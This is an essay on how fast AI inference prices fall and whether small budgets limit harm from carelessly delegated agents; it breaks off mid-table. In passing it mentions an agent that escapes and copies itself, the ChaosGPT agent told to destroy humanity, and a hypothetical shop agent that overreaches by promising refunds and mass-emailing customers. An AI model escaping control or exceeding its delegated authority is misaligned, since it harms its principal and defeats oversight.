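# Falling AI inference prices and the agents a hobbyist can afford

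## Why would running costs limit what a careless user's AI agent can do?

AI inference means running a trained model to produce output. A developer pays to train a model once, but somebody pays for inference every time the model runs. Companies bill inference by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Over the past few years, the price for any given quality of output has dropped quickly, and people have started giving models whole jobs instead of single questions.

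One argument for optimism about AI risk is that careless people can do only so much harm with AI because they can afford only so much of it. Whether that holds depends on what they would be paying for, how much it costs, and how fast the cost is changing.

Suppose a man who sells used camera lenses online is sick of answering buyers. He gives an AI agent the passwords to his shop and his email, tells it to clear the stock by the end of the month, and goes to bed. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* defines an agent as an AI system that can "pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision". In practice, it is a model working in a loop. The model only turns text into more text, so ordinary software called the harness runs the loop. It gives the model the task and the history so far, carries out the action in the model's reply (such as lowering a price or sending an email),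 adds the result to the history, and calls the model again. Every round uses tokens, and a long run uses many because the harness generally resends the growing history each time. The seller is the agent's principal, meaning the person it acts for and the one who pays the bill.

By morning the agent may have sold eleven lenses, but it may also have promised refunds the seller can't cover and written to every customer he has had since 2014. Handing work to an agent isn't reckless in itself. Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, compares it with ordinary management and lists what good delegation needs: a clear outcome, enough authority and resources, constraints, checks on progress, and a way to escalate problems. The seller supplied the outcome and the authority but skipped the rest, so the only remaining limit is his subscription, which stops the agent when the month's allowance runs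 out.

### Capability and power

How much can go wrong with a careless user's agent depends on its capability and its power, which people easily confuse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distinguish the two in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay which mainly argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Capability is what a system can do. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and think it is what matters for AI's effects.

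Narayanan and Kapoor describe disaster as happening in two steps. Rising capability gives AI systems more and more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. People who expect superintelligence have mostly given up on keeping capability from turning into power, so they focus on alignment, the attempt to keep even a very powerful system from acting against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably rise indefinitely, but they want to stop it from turning into power. Their tools include audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system at a preset threshold, and least privilege, the security rule that nobody gets more access than the job requires.

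The lens seller's agent shows why it is useful to distinguish capability from power. The same model would have far more power in a bank's payments department, even though its capability would be the same.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that replacing "intelligence" with "power" obscures more than it clarifies. Nobody can rank Mozart against Einstein, but Mozart is definitely smarter than a tree shrew, and the group expects AI to open a similar gap over people. It also expects a superintelligent system to get around bottlenecks, for instance by influencing bureaucracies, so that its capability would bring it power. The budget argument, however, is about AI that a person can rent for pocket money, not superintelligence.

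Audits and circuit breakers only work if somebody sets them up, and a user who skipped the progress checks won't commission an audit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to see a system succeed at small tasks before they trust it with large ones, which is plausible, but a private person at home has no such procedure. The budget argument is attractive because a limit on what he can spend constrains him whether he cares or not.

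### The budget argument

No single author states the argument whole. It is a reconstruction from pieces that different people hold, some of them for other purposes:

1. Some users will delegate recklessly to AI agents.
2. The most reckless users have small budgets.
3. An agent's reach (how much it can change in the world) grows with what its principal can spend.
4. A small budget buys little capability or little running time.
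5. So the least careful users do limited harm.

Hardly anyone disputes that some people will be reckless. The AI Futures Project team complain that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the speed. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot isn't being reckless, so the figure shows only that people adopt AI without waiting for permission. The online essay *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* is more relevant. It describes a few people who want to make AI as capable and independent as possible out of conviction, and others who do things just to see what would happen. Its example is ChaosGPT, an agent whose operator told it to destroy humanity.

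The test assumes that reckless users are also short of money, but the evidence for this is thin. In *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, Leicht describes the usual suspects in discussions of AI misuse as "actors with limited resources and unlimited malicious intent", but these are people such as extortionists, who are malicious rather than careless. Narayanan and Kapoor offer indirect evidence from self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a strong safety culture, leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit, and they think lax safety was partly to blame. So carelessness can cost a firm its money. But Tesla, which they also call aggressive, has so far faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny without a comparable collapse, and four car projects are very weak evidence about hobbyists. They also accept that a careless company could be so large that its eventual bankruptcy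 would be no consolation.

The link between spending and reach is better supported. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) examines the use of extra computation on each request to improve a model's answers. When performance depends on this extra computation, users with more money get more capable AI. Ord notes that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for access to the versions that use the most computation. But he adds that someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information for a chemical or biological weapon, can spend the whole budget on those. A spending limit therefore restricts how much an agent can do more than it restricts how difficult a single task can be. Reach can also come from things that are free, such as the lens seller's passwords.

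Leicht and Ord both hold that small budgets buy little, but each attaches a condition. Leicht was writing after OpenAI had announced its o3 model but before anyone outside could use it, when it looked as if the best answers would need enormous clusters of chips. A criminal running a free model at home couldn't get top-tier output. He would have to spend heavily at one of a few big services, which are fairly good at stopping abuse. Ord reasons similarly about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If each copy needs vast amounts of inference to perform well, a free download is less useful and worries him less. His argument depends on developers greatly increasing the computation used to run models, and not using it mainly to train better ones. Leicht's argument holds only for a time, because it seems to him a foregone conclusion that costs will fall far enough to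 bring decentralised misuse back.

Leicht comes close to concluding that running costs limit what malicious users' agents can do in the short term, but none of these writers concludes this about careless users. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who seem likely to agree, don't mention what the deployer could afford when they consider an inconspicuous deployer whose agent escapes and copies itself. They treat the case as a misalignment risk and look to hardened infrastructure for protection. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at "at most a few months", so they can't consistently rely much on users' budgets as a limit.

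### How small is a small budget?

Three budgets can represent what a hobbyist might spend: $20 a month, $200 a month, or about $2,000 once on hardware. The monthly figures are familiar subscription prices. Leicht recalls that $20 a month bought the best AI assistance in the world until OpenAI charged $200 a month for the pro version of its o1 model. The hardware figure roughly represents the price of a good home computer that can run an open-weight model. Spread over three years, it comes to about $56 a month before electricity.

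These budgets limit agents in different ways. For an agent that runs nonstop through a 30-day month (720 hours), $20 comes to under three cents an hour and $200 to about 28 cents. A subscriber using a strong model is likely to be limited by how long the agent can run. Use of a home machine isn't metered, so its owner can run an agent for as long as the hardware lasts, but the agent is less capable because only smaller models fit.

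### Three things people call the price of AI

The claim that a small budget buys little depends on the price of AI, which can mean at least three things. The price per token is the figure on a provider's price list. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which anyone can buy a stated level of performance on a given date. The price of the newest capability is the cost of the hardest task that the best models have just become able to do.

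The cost of a given job can fall while the cost of the hardest job an AI agent can finish rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that this year's best model costs $10 per million tokens, and the hardest job it can finish is fixing a difficult software bug, which takes a million tokens and so costs $10. Next year's best model costs $5 per million tokens and can write a whole small program, but it needs 8 million tokens to do so, which costs $40. Meanwhile, a lesser model at $1 per million tokens has become good enough to fix the bug. It needs 1.5 million tokens because it makes more false starts, but the fix now costs only $1.50.

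| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, best model | $10 | $5 |
| Cheapest way to fix the bug (fixed capability) | $10 | $1.50 |
| Hardest job the best model can finish (newest capability) | $10 | $40 |

Over the year, the token price halved and the bug fix got 85% cheaper, but the newest capability costs four times as much. Someone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that AI was moving out of a hobbyist's reach. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord from a research group that tracks AI trends, describes the same two trends in real models. New, harder tasks have a large running cost, and adding customers doesn't spread that cost out as it does the cost of training. But the price of reaching a given capability level drops rapidly.

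The budget argument depends on the price of a fixed level of capability. If an agent with a given ability could do serious damage in careless hands, it still can after better agents exist. Toner makes a parallel point about policy in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A government that wants to follow the frontier can watch the few most expensive systems, but one that fears a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, has to watch for systems that keep getting cheaper.

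One reply is that big spenders improve too. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write performance as a function of the money invested, p = f(i), where f rises over time. A given performance then needs less money each year (the access effect), and a given sum buys more performance (the performance effect). Big spenders stay ahead and can use their better models to defend everyone else. The model is about training costs, though the logic seems to apply to running costs too. How well this defence protects people depends on the field. Pilz and colleagues think it could work in cybersecurity, where defenders might use a leading model to find software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker ones, but they warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker.

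### Slow compared with what?

The budget argument can still hold as prices fall, but only if they fall slowly compared with the time society takes to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. Toner calls the time available for this an "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its becoming available to everyone.

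The arithmetic is short. Say that an agent with some troubling ability costs P dollars a month to run full time when it first appears, that a hobbyist can spend B dollars a month, and that the fixed-capability price falls by a factor of k each year. The hobbyist can afford the agent after

L = log(P/B) / log(k) years.

The affordability lag, L, is the time it takes for an agent's price to fall to what a user can pay. If an agent costs $20,000 a month to run and the user has $200 a month, the price has to fall a hundredfold. That takes 6.6 years if the price halves every year, and two years if it falls tenfold every year. Cutting the budget to $20 adds 3.3 years in the slow case but only one in the fast case, so a careless user's budget makes little difference to the lag when prices fall quickly.

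Adaptation can be very slow. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. They use this history to show that AI's economic effects will be gradual, but it also suggests that defences will be slow to improve. Schools, hospitals and power grids, which they list among the under-defended, will presumably adapt at an organisation's pace. An attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt anything, as the two concede in their later essay, and neither does the lens seller.

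Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer: delaying wide release, and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier so that preparation can start sooner. She limits her case to deliberate misuse and is "much less sanguine" about systems that slip out of human control. A neglected agent falls between the two, since nobody means any harm and the model may only be making ordinary mistakes. Some of the preparation for misuse should still help, because an email filter or a bank's fraud check can stop a bad message or payment whether it comes from a criminal, a malfunction or an agent whose owner is asleep.

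## How fast has the price of a given level of capability fallen?

The affordability lag depends on k, the factor by which the price of a fixed level of capability falls each year. Published estimates of k range from less than 2 to about 900. They are mostly based on overlapping data and sensible methods, but they are for the prices of different things, some of which matter much more than others to someone who wants to run an agent.

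### Pricing the same ability at different dates

Estimates that hold ability constant use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for scoring models. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests how well AI models complete long tasks, defines "expenditure at fixed score" as the least money needed for an agent to reach a chosen score. The measure is undefined for an agent that can't reach the score at any price. To get a price history, an analyst chooses a score, finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fits an exponential curve to those prices. The curve's rate of decline gives the yearly fall in price.

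In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks. One was GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. OpenAI's original GPT-4 got 33% of them right. Over the next 21 months, these models offered at least that score for less and less money:

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | Score |
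|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

From the first row to the last, the price fell about 310-fold, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI's headline figure for the same data is 40-fold a year. The rates differ because Epoch AI's curve starts at $53.03, well above what OpenAI charged, and ends at $0.08, below the price of Phi 4. Neither figure is a mistake, but the gap between them shows that six prices give only a rough estimate of the rate. Nearly all of the fall happened in the first 14 months, after which the cheapest price changed by one cent. The capability level is also low, given that guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right.

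Across all six benchmarks, Epoch AI's estimates of how fast prices fell range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. At the slow end, the price of matching mid-2023's GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell from $3.25 to $0.12 per million tokens in 18 months. The fastest rate seems to be for matching GPT-4o's May 2024 performance on GPQA Diamond. The fitted price fell 53-fold in seven months, from $11.09 to $0.21 by December, which would be nearly 900-fold if it continued for a year. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls are all recent and may not persist.

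### Simpler rules from price lists

An older estimate, made in 2024 by Guido Appenzeller of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), is that the price falls tenfold a year, a trend he called "LLMflation". In the summary in *Photons = Tokens* (2026), the price of a fixed benchmark score fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.06 in late 2024. Epoch AI's table supports the estimate, though an investor in AI companies has reason to like such a number. In the table, the price of the cheapest model at GPT-3's level on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from $60 to $0.07 over nearly the same period.

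Stanford's AI Index reports a faster fall, over 280-fold in about two years. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* quotes the Index's figures for GPT-3.5-level performance, which fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Both prices also appear in Epoch AI's table, so the Index's figure is hardly independent evidence.

Other estimates track list prices without holding quality constant. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price of a million tokens falls from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or roughly fourfold a year. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares the $60 that GPT-3 cost in 2020 with the $1 that OpenAI charged for input to GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its mid-2026 family, and finds only a twofold fall each year. A single price cut can noticeably change such an average.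 OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July 2026 (Willison, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026), and at $0.20 the six-year average becomes about 2.5-fold a year.

Luna can do far more than GPT-3 could, so these figures understate how fast the price of GPT-3's level of capability fell. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship from eleven weeks before Luna's launch, is closer to Luna in ability. Luna launched at a fifth of GPT-5.5's price per token. On the 23 benchmarks with scores for both, Luna did better on nine and worse on fourteen. Its weaknesses included recalling details from very long texts, which matters for an agent on a long run.

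### The price of a whole test

A reasoning model can have a lower price per token than another model and still cost more per question, because it uses many tokens to write out its working before it answers. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the cost of complete test runs. It multiplies each model's lowest available price by the number of tokens the model used when Epoch AI tested it. The prices cover April 2024 to November 2025 and come from the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis, a site that compares AI models.

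They did this for GPQA Diamond, for a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and for SWE-bench Verified, in which a model repairs real bugs in software projects. Their GPQA data hold 138 prices for 93 models, but for SWE-bench they had only 21 prices for 19 models. For each benchmark they fitted

log(price of the test) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + error

where t is time and the logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)). The logit stretches the scale near the top, so that a step from 90% to 95% counts for nearly four times as much as one from 50% to 55%. The number of interest is β₂, the change in price over time at a constant score. If t is in years and β₂ is −1.67, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

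The main results exclude every model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price. This leaves only the models that a buyer looking for the best value would consider.

| Yearly fall in price | Best-value models | 90% interval | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| AIME (mock) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

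Gundlach and colleagues summarize the first column as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price per year. Prices fall more slowly when all models are included, which they attribute to developers aiming at something else, such as speed. The filter also makes the fall steeper almost by construction, because it removes new models that offer no improvement. The SWE-bench estimate in the last row is the weakest, because the data are consistent with anything from a price rise (a factor below 1) to a 32-fold yearly fall.

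The rate of decline varied widely around the averages. When the team sorted the GPQA models into bands by score and tracked the cheapest model in each, the price fell by a factor of 31 per year in the top band and 1.7 in the bottom one. They suggest that different technical or economic forces may affect the stronger models. A simpler explanation may be that models in the bottom band already cost so little that there wasn't much left to cut.

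### The price of a single answer

Epoch AI returned to the subject in September 2026 with *The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. They also measure the price of finished answers, using the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date, whether that is another model, a different reasoning setting or a smaller token limit. They find that this price has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. By comparison, they estimate that DNA sequencing became 1.84 times cheaper each year between 2001 and 2025, and computing 1.51 times cheaper each year between 1940 and 2001.

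Their most striking example, which Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* recounts, is again GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3 scored 75%, after a correction for guessing, at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. At Luna's launch price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 buys fewer than 70 tokens, so the fall presumably includes the fivefold price cut that OpenAI announced on 30 July.

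Emberson and Roodman also found that the price of an ability falls more slowly the longer it has been available. Averaged over five benchmarks, the price falls 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a new level, but only 32% a quarter two years later. That is a slowdown from about 75-fold a year to a little under fivefold. One possible reason, which they didn't test, is that the first company to offer an ability can charge extra until its rivals catch up. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that if part of the fall comes from the loss of such a premium, the cost of producing the answers fell more slowly than their price.

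Some of the largest price drops reported in the press should be read with caution. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes a fall by a factor of hundreds of thousands within five years, but notes that Epoch AI measured prices only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier decline.

The price of a correct answer should also include the cost of failed attempts. *Cost-of-Pass* defines its measure as the expected cost of generating one correct solution. If each attempt costs two cents and one in four succeeds, a correct solution costs eight cents on average. For complex quantitative tasks, the lowest such cost roughly halved every few months over a year. The rate varies by benchmark, and Gundlach and colleagues quote results from the same paper in which the cost fell by a factor of 24.5 per year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2 on another.

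### A consumer price index for AI

Statistical agencies face a similar problem with computers, which improve so quickly that last year's model is a poor guide to this year's prices. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applied the agencies' methods to AI. A matched-model index follows the price of each product for as long as it stays on sale. A hedonic index instead estimates how much buyers pay for quality and asks what happens to price when quality stays constant. In Zhu's version, the regression is

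log(price per token) = α + β · θ + δₜ + error

where θ is a model's capability, estimated from scores on many benchmarks at once, and δₜ captures the general price level in month t.

Zhu compared the two methods using 21,024 listed prices from 86 providers, covering January 2025 to July 2026. Matched models became only 7% cheaper a year, because companies rarely change a model's price after release. At constant capability, prices fell about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of this decline came from better models entering at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. Half of it occurred in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when the small versions of GPT-5 did.

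The best estimate is that Zhu's index rose about 5% between January and July 2026, though the uncertainty interval includes a moderate fall. The period ends just as OpenAI cut Luna's price, so the index can hardly reflect that cut.

Zhu also tried to price completed tasks, but the attempt failed because Artificial Analysis counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to assume the same counts for earlier months. One version of the series rises by 0.31 a year in logs, another by 0.79, and a third falls by 0.48, and every interval includes zero. The latest version of the paper, from November 2026, withdraws the first version's per-task result, so the paper doesn't contradict Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold fall. The series covers only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of cheapest options.

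### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond | Tokens from the cheapest adequate model | March 2023 to December 2024 | 40 times |
| Emberson and Roodman | Answers by the cheapest route | Since 2023 | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Test runs on best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 12 times |
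| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | The median token, whatever its quality | Early 2023 to early 2026 | 4 times |
| Zhu | Tokens at constant capability, all models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Epoch AI's first study includes 2023, when GPT-4 was expensive and had few rivals, while Gundlach and colleagues start in April 2024 and Zhu starts in 2025. Prices in a young market can collapse once and never do so again.

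The measured rate of decline also depends on whether prices are compared per token or per task. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their rates are lower than those in Epoch AI's first study, since recent models, especially reasoning models, use more tokens.

The choice of models matters at least as much. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, reports the cost of individual answers. For questions that both generations can answer, the median fully correct answer costs $0.039 from models released since July 2026, a modest saving from $0.052 for those released before 2026. On any one question, though, a correct answer has become more expensive, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. But the cost of reaching a given overall score fell sharply, since much cheaper models can now reach it. Switching to the cheapest adequate model therefore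 saves a great deal, though someone who always buys the current model may notice no saving.

Zhu weighted the 2025 prices of 56 models by their use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to many providers. At constant capability, the weighted prices fell by a factor of about 21 that year, compared with 7 when every model counted equally. This covers only one year on one marketplace, but it suggests that an index that gives obscure and popular models equal weight will understate what buyers gain.

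Some of the remaining difference between estimates comes from the starting level of capability, because prices fall faster for new, expensive abilities than for old ones that are already cheap. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price above a fixed level of capability, a method close to Epoch AI's. That price fell by a factor of only 1.6 a year for models above the January 2025 median, and 2.3 a year for models above the 75th percentile. The slower rate is close to the 1.7 that Gundlach and colleagues found in their bottom band.

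Finally, leaked test questions can make prices seem to fall faster than they do. A model trained on the questions scores above its real ability, so the price of a given score falls faster than the price of the ability. Zhu checked the benchmarks that anchor the capability scale and found that six of the nine testable ones behaved differently for models from different years, as one would expect after a leak, though Zhu grants that there could be other reasons. Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them, which the index depends on. The main estimate of the price decline dropped from 1.7 to 1.4 times a year, and its interval then included no fall at all. With another treatment of measurement error, the estimate dropped from 2.4 to 1.5. Nobody has run the same check on Epoch AI's or Gundlach's rates, which are probably somewhat too high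 for the same reason.

### Which rate fits agents?

The lens seller wants to complete a sale and cares about the number of tokens only because it affects his bill. The rate of price decline for agents should therefore come from the price of whole tasks, using the cheapest models that can do them. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that most users don't keep switching to the best deal, but the budget argument is about what careless people can afford, and only some of them need to shop around for it to hold.

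By those standards, Zhu's estimate of 1.7 times a year is too low and the 40 from Epoch AI's first study is too high. That leaves the range of 5 to 13 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues and Emberson and Roodman found. But most of that evidence concerns short questions, such as the mathematics, science and puzzle games that Emberson and Roodman used. The one test that resembles an agent's work is SWE-bench Verified, where the estimate is 4.7 times a year and is based on 13 data points.

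Even that estimate omits any change in the discount that providers give on repeated, or cached, tokens. This discount matters for agents because much of an agent's input is history it has already sent. Cached tokens make up a significant part of the cost on SWE-bench, but Gundlach and colleagues had no historical prices for them and used current ones.

A reasonable central guess is that the price of a given level of agent capability falls about fivefold a year, with threefold as a cautious figure and tenfold as a fast one. Prices for newly released abilities may fall faster in their first months. An agent that starts out a hundred times too expensive for its user would become affordable in two years at the fast rate, 2.9 years at the central rate and 4.2 years at the cautious one. At Zhu's rate of 1.7-fold a year, it would take nearly nine years, so using the wrong kind of index could make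 the budget limit seem much longer-lasting than it is.

### What makes the price fall

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall into algorithms, hardware and competition. They reason that anyone can host an open-weight model, so its price should stay near the cost of the computation, and a fall in that price should reflect technical progress. On GPQA Diamond, the best-value open-weight models became 4.6 times cheaper a year. The price of a given amount of hardware performance drops about 30% a year, a factor of 1.4. Dividing it out leaves about 3.2 for algorithms, a broad term that here includes better training data and more efficient designs. The faster fall among best-value models of every kind then leaves a factor of about 1.2 for competition:

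5.3 ≈ 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.4 (hardware) × 1.2 (competition)

For AIME, the same division gives 3.3 for algorithms and 2.5 for competition. The algorithm figures for the two benchmarks are encouragingly close, though the intervals are wide (1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond).

*Photons = Tokens* gives Appenzeller's more concrete list of causes: better chips, tighter margins, software improvements, better training, smaller models that match larger ones, and quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Some of these improvements can't continue for long. Quantisation has already gone from 16 bits per number to 4, which leaves only two halvings before one bit. Smaller models and better software have no such obvious limit. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* also credits distillation, in which developers train a compact model to reproduce some of the abilities of a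 much larger one.

Luna's price cut shows how these causes mix. OpenAI credited much of the cut to another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had used to spread work more evenly across its machines and to find calculations that it could do in advance or skip. But PYMNTS reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and its competitors Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks. An outsider can't tell how much of Luna's price cut came from better engineering and how much from a lower profit margin.

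### What could slow the fall

A shortage of computing power is the most obvious thing that could slow the fall in prices. DeLong, in *"Agentic AI" Is a Bonfire of the Tokens*, names chip factories, power grids and company profits as the limits on AI's growth. Demand is rising. Fortune (2026) reports that spending on language models has risen even though the price of a token has fallen more than 90% since 2023, and compares this with the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If demand for tokens outgrows the supply of chips, memory or electricity, providers can charge more for the same computation.

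Epoch AI's researchers have estimated how many tokens all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce and compared that with demand. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts their announcements, also includes their forecast that no data centre will have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The forecast covers only the largest single site, and total capacity can keep growing through smaller ones.

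The three-part split suggests that only a severe chip shortage would stop prices falling. If hardware stopped getting cheaper and competition could not reduce margins any further, better algorithms would still cut prices by a factor of about 3.2 a year on the GPQA figures. If the price of computation doubled every year, prices would fall by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The price of computation would have to more than triple every year to stop the decline. A long shortage could do more damage than these figures imply, because researchers also need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

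Shrinking profit margins are more certain to stop lowering prices, since competition can only remove a profit once. Margins could also widen again. Clubic describes companies in a price war while they pay for enormous investments, with Alphabet alone planning to spend $195 to $205 billion in 2026. A company that sells cheaply to win customers may later need to raise its prices, which would be easier with fewer competitors. Hobbyists would have some protection as long as good open-weight models existed, because any host could undercut an inflated price.

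List prices showed no sign of upward pressure in the second half of 2026. After the July price cut, Latent Space noted that Luna at its highest effort setting scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, the same score as the full GPT-5.4 at one of its highest settings.

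## What does it cost to run an agent for a task, a day or a month?

The cost of running an agent depends on the price per token and the number of tokens it uses. Token use is easy to underestimate because the user pays repeatedly for text the agent has already read.

### The bill for one run

A turn is one pass through an agent's loop, such as looking up an order for the lens seller and recording the result. The harness resends the history on every turn because the model retains nothing between calls.

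Providers charge one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one for output tokens, which it writes. Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, write the cost of a run as a sum over all its turns:

cost = Σ (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The input on each turn includes the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, any retrieved documents and the user's latest message, but the history is the part that keeps growing. If the first prompt has S tokens and each turn adds m more, then n turns need

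total input = nS + m · n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns, because every turn rereads all the turns before it.

Suppose the seller's agent starts with a 2,000-token prompt and runs for 100 turns. Each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history, 500 from the model and 1,500 from a tool. The model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 200,000 on the last, for a total of 10.1 million over all 100 turns. At $4 per million input tokens, that costs $40.40. The output is only 50,000 tokens, or $1.00 at $20 per million, so the whole run costs $41.40.

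Nearly all of that money goes to rereading earlier tokens. The full record of the run is about 200,000 tokens long, and the seller paid for each token about fifty times on average. Doubling the job to 200 turns would have raised the input to 40.2 million tokens and quadrupled the bill to about $163.

### How caching cuts the bill

Few people need to pay $41 for that run, because the large providers offer prompt caching. The provider stores its work on a prompt and, when the next prompt opens with the same text, reuses that work and charges less.

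The example uses the prices of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for long-running coding and office work. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists it at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Storing new text in the cache costs $5 per million tokens, a quarter more than ordinary input. Reading it back costs $0.20 per million, a twentieth of the ordinary input price. For most of Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's current flagship models, reading from the cache costs a tenth of the ordinary input price.

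| | Tokens | No caching | Cached text at a tenth | Cached text at a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated input | 9.9 million | $39.60 | $3.96 | $1.98 |
| New input | 200,000 | $0.80 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Output | 50,000 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | | $41.40 | $5.96 | $3.98 |

Charging cached text at a tenth of the input price cuts the cost of the run to about a seventh, even after the charge for storing text. Lowering that rate to a twentieth takes another third off the bill, while the advertised input and output prices stay the same. In October 2025, Anthropic still generally charged a tenth. A price index that follows only the advertised prices will therefore miss some of the recent fall in what agents cost. Gundlach and colleagues had to leave this gap in their estimate for SWE-bench Verified.

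How much a user saves depends on the harness. Ali and colleagues express this as an effective input price:

effective price = input price × (1 − h(1 − κ))

where h is the share of input tokens that come from the cache and κ is the cached price as a fraction of the ordinary one. In the Opus 5.5 example, h is 98% and κ is 0.05, so a million input tokens cost about 28 cents on average, before the small extra charge for storage. If only half the input came from the cache, they would cost $2.10.

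A badly designed harness can easily have a low h. The provider can reuse a stored prompt only up to the first point where the new one differs, so if a harness puts the current time at the top of every prompt, the user pays full price for everything after it. Ali and colleagues' harness puts the clock, the file list and anything else that changes at the end. When they sent the same opening twice, 7,876 of 7,886 tokens came from the cache.

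Cached text also expires. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes, or for an hour if the user pays twice the ordinary input price to store it. This rarely affects an agent that works steadily, but one that runs every half hour to check for work can miss the five-minute cache every time.

Caching makes rereading cheaper but doesn't reduce the amount of it. With caching, a 200-turn run on Opus 5.5 costs $11.96, still three times the price of a 100-turn run. To slow the growth, the harness has to shorten the history, either by replacing old turns with a summary (called compaction) or by moving bulky tool results into files. Splitting a job in two also helps if the second run doesn't need the details of the first. Two 50-turn runs would use 5.1 million input tokens in total, about half as many as one 100-turn run.

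### From one run to a month

An agent's monthly bill depends on the cost of each run and how fast the agent works. The table below assumes a new 100-turn run every hour, which allows 36 seconds per turn for the model to write its reply and the tool to respond. It uses Anthropic's prices from November 2026 and OpenAI's from late September, and includes the charges for storing text.

| Model | One run | Nonstop day | Nonstop 30-day month | Hours that $200 buys |
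|---|---|---|---|---|
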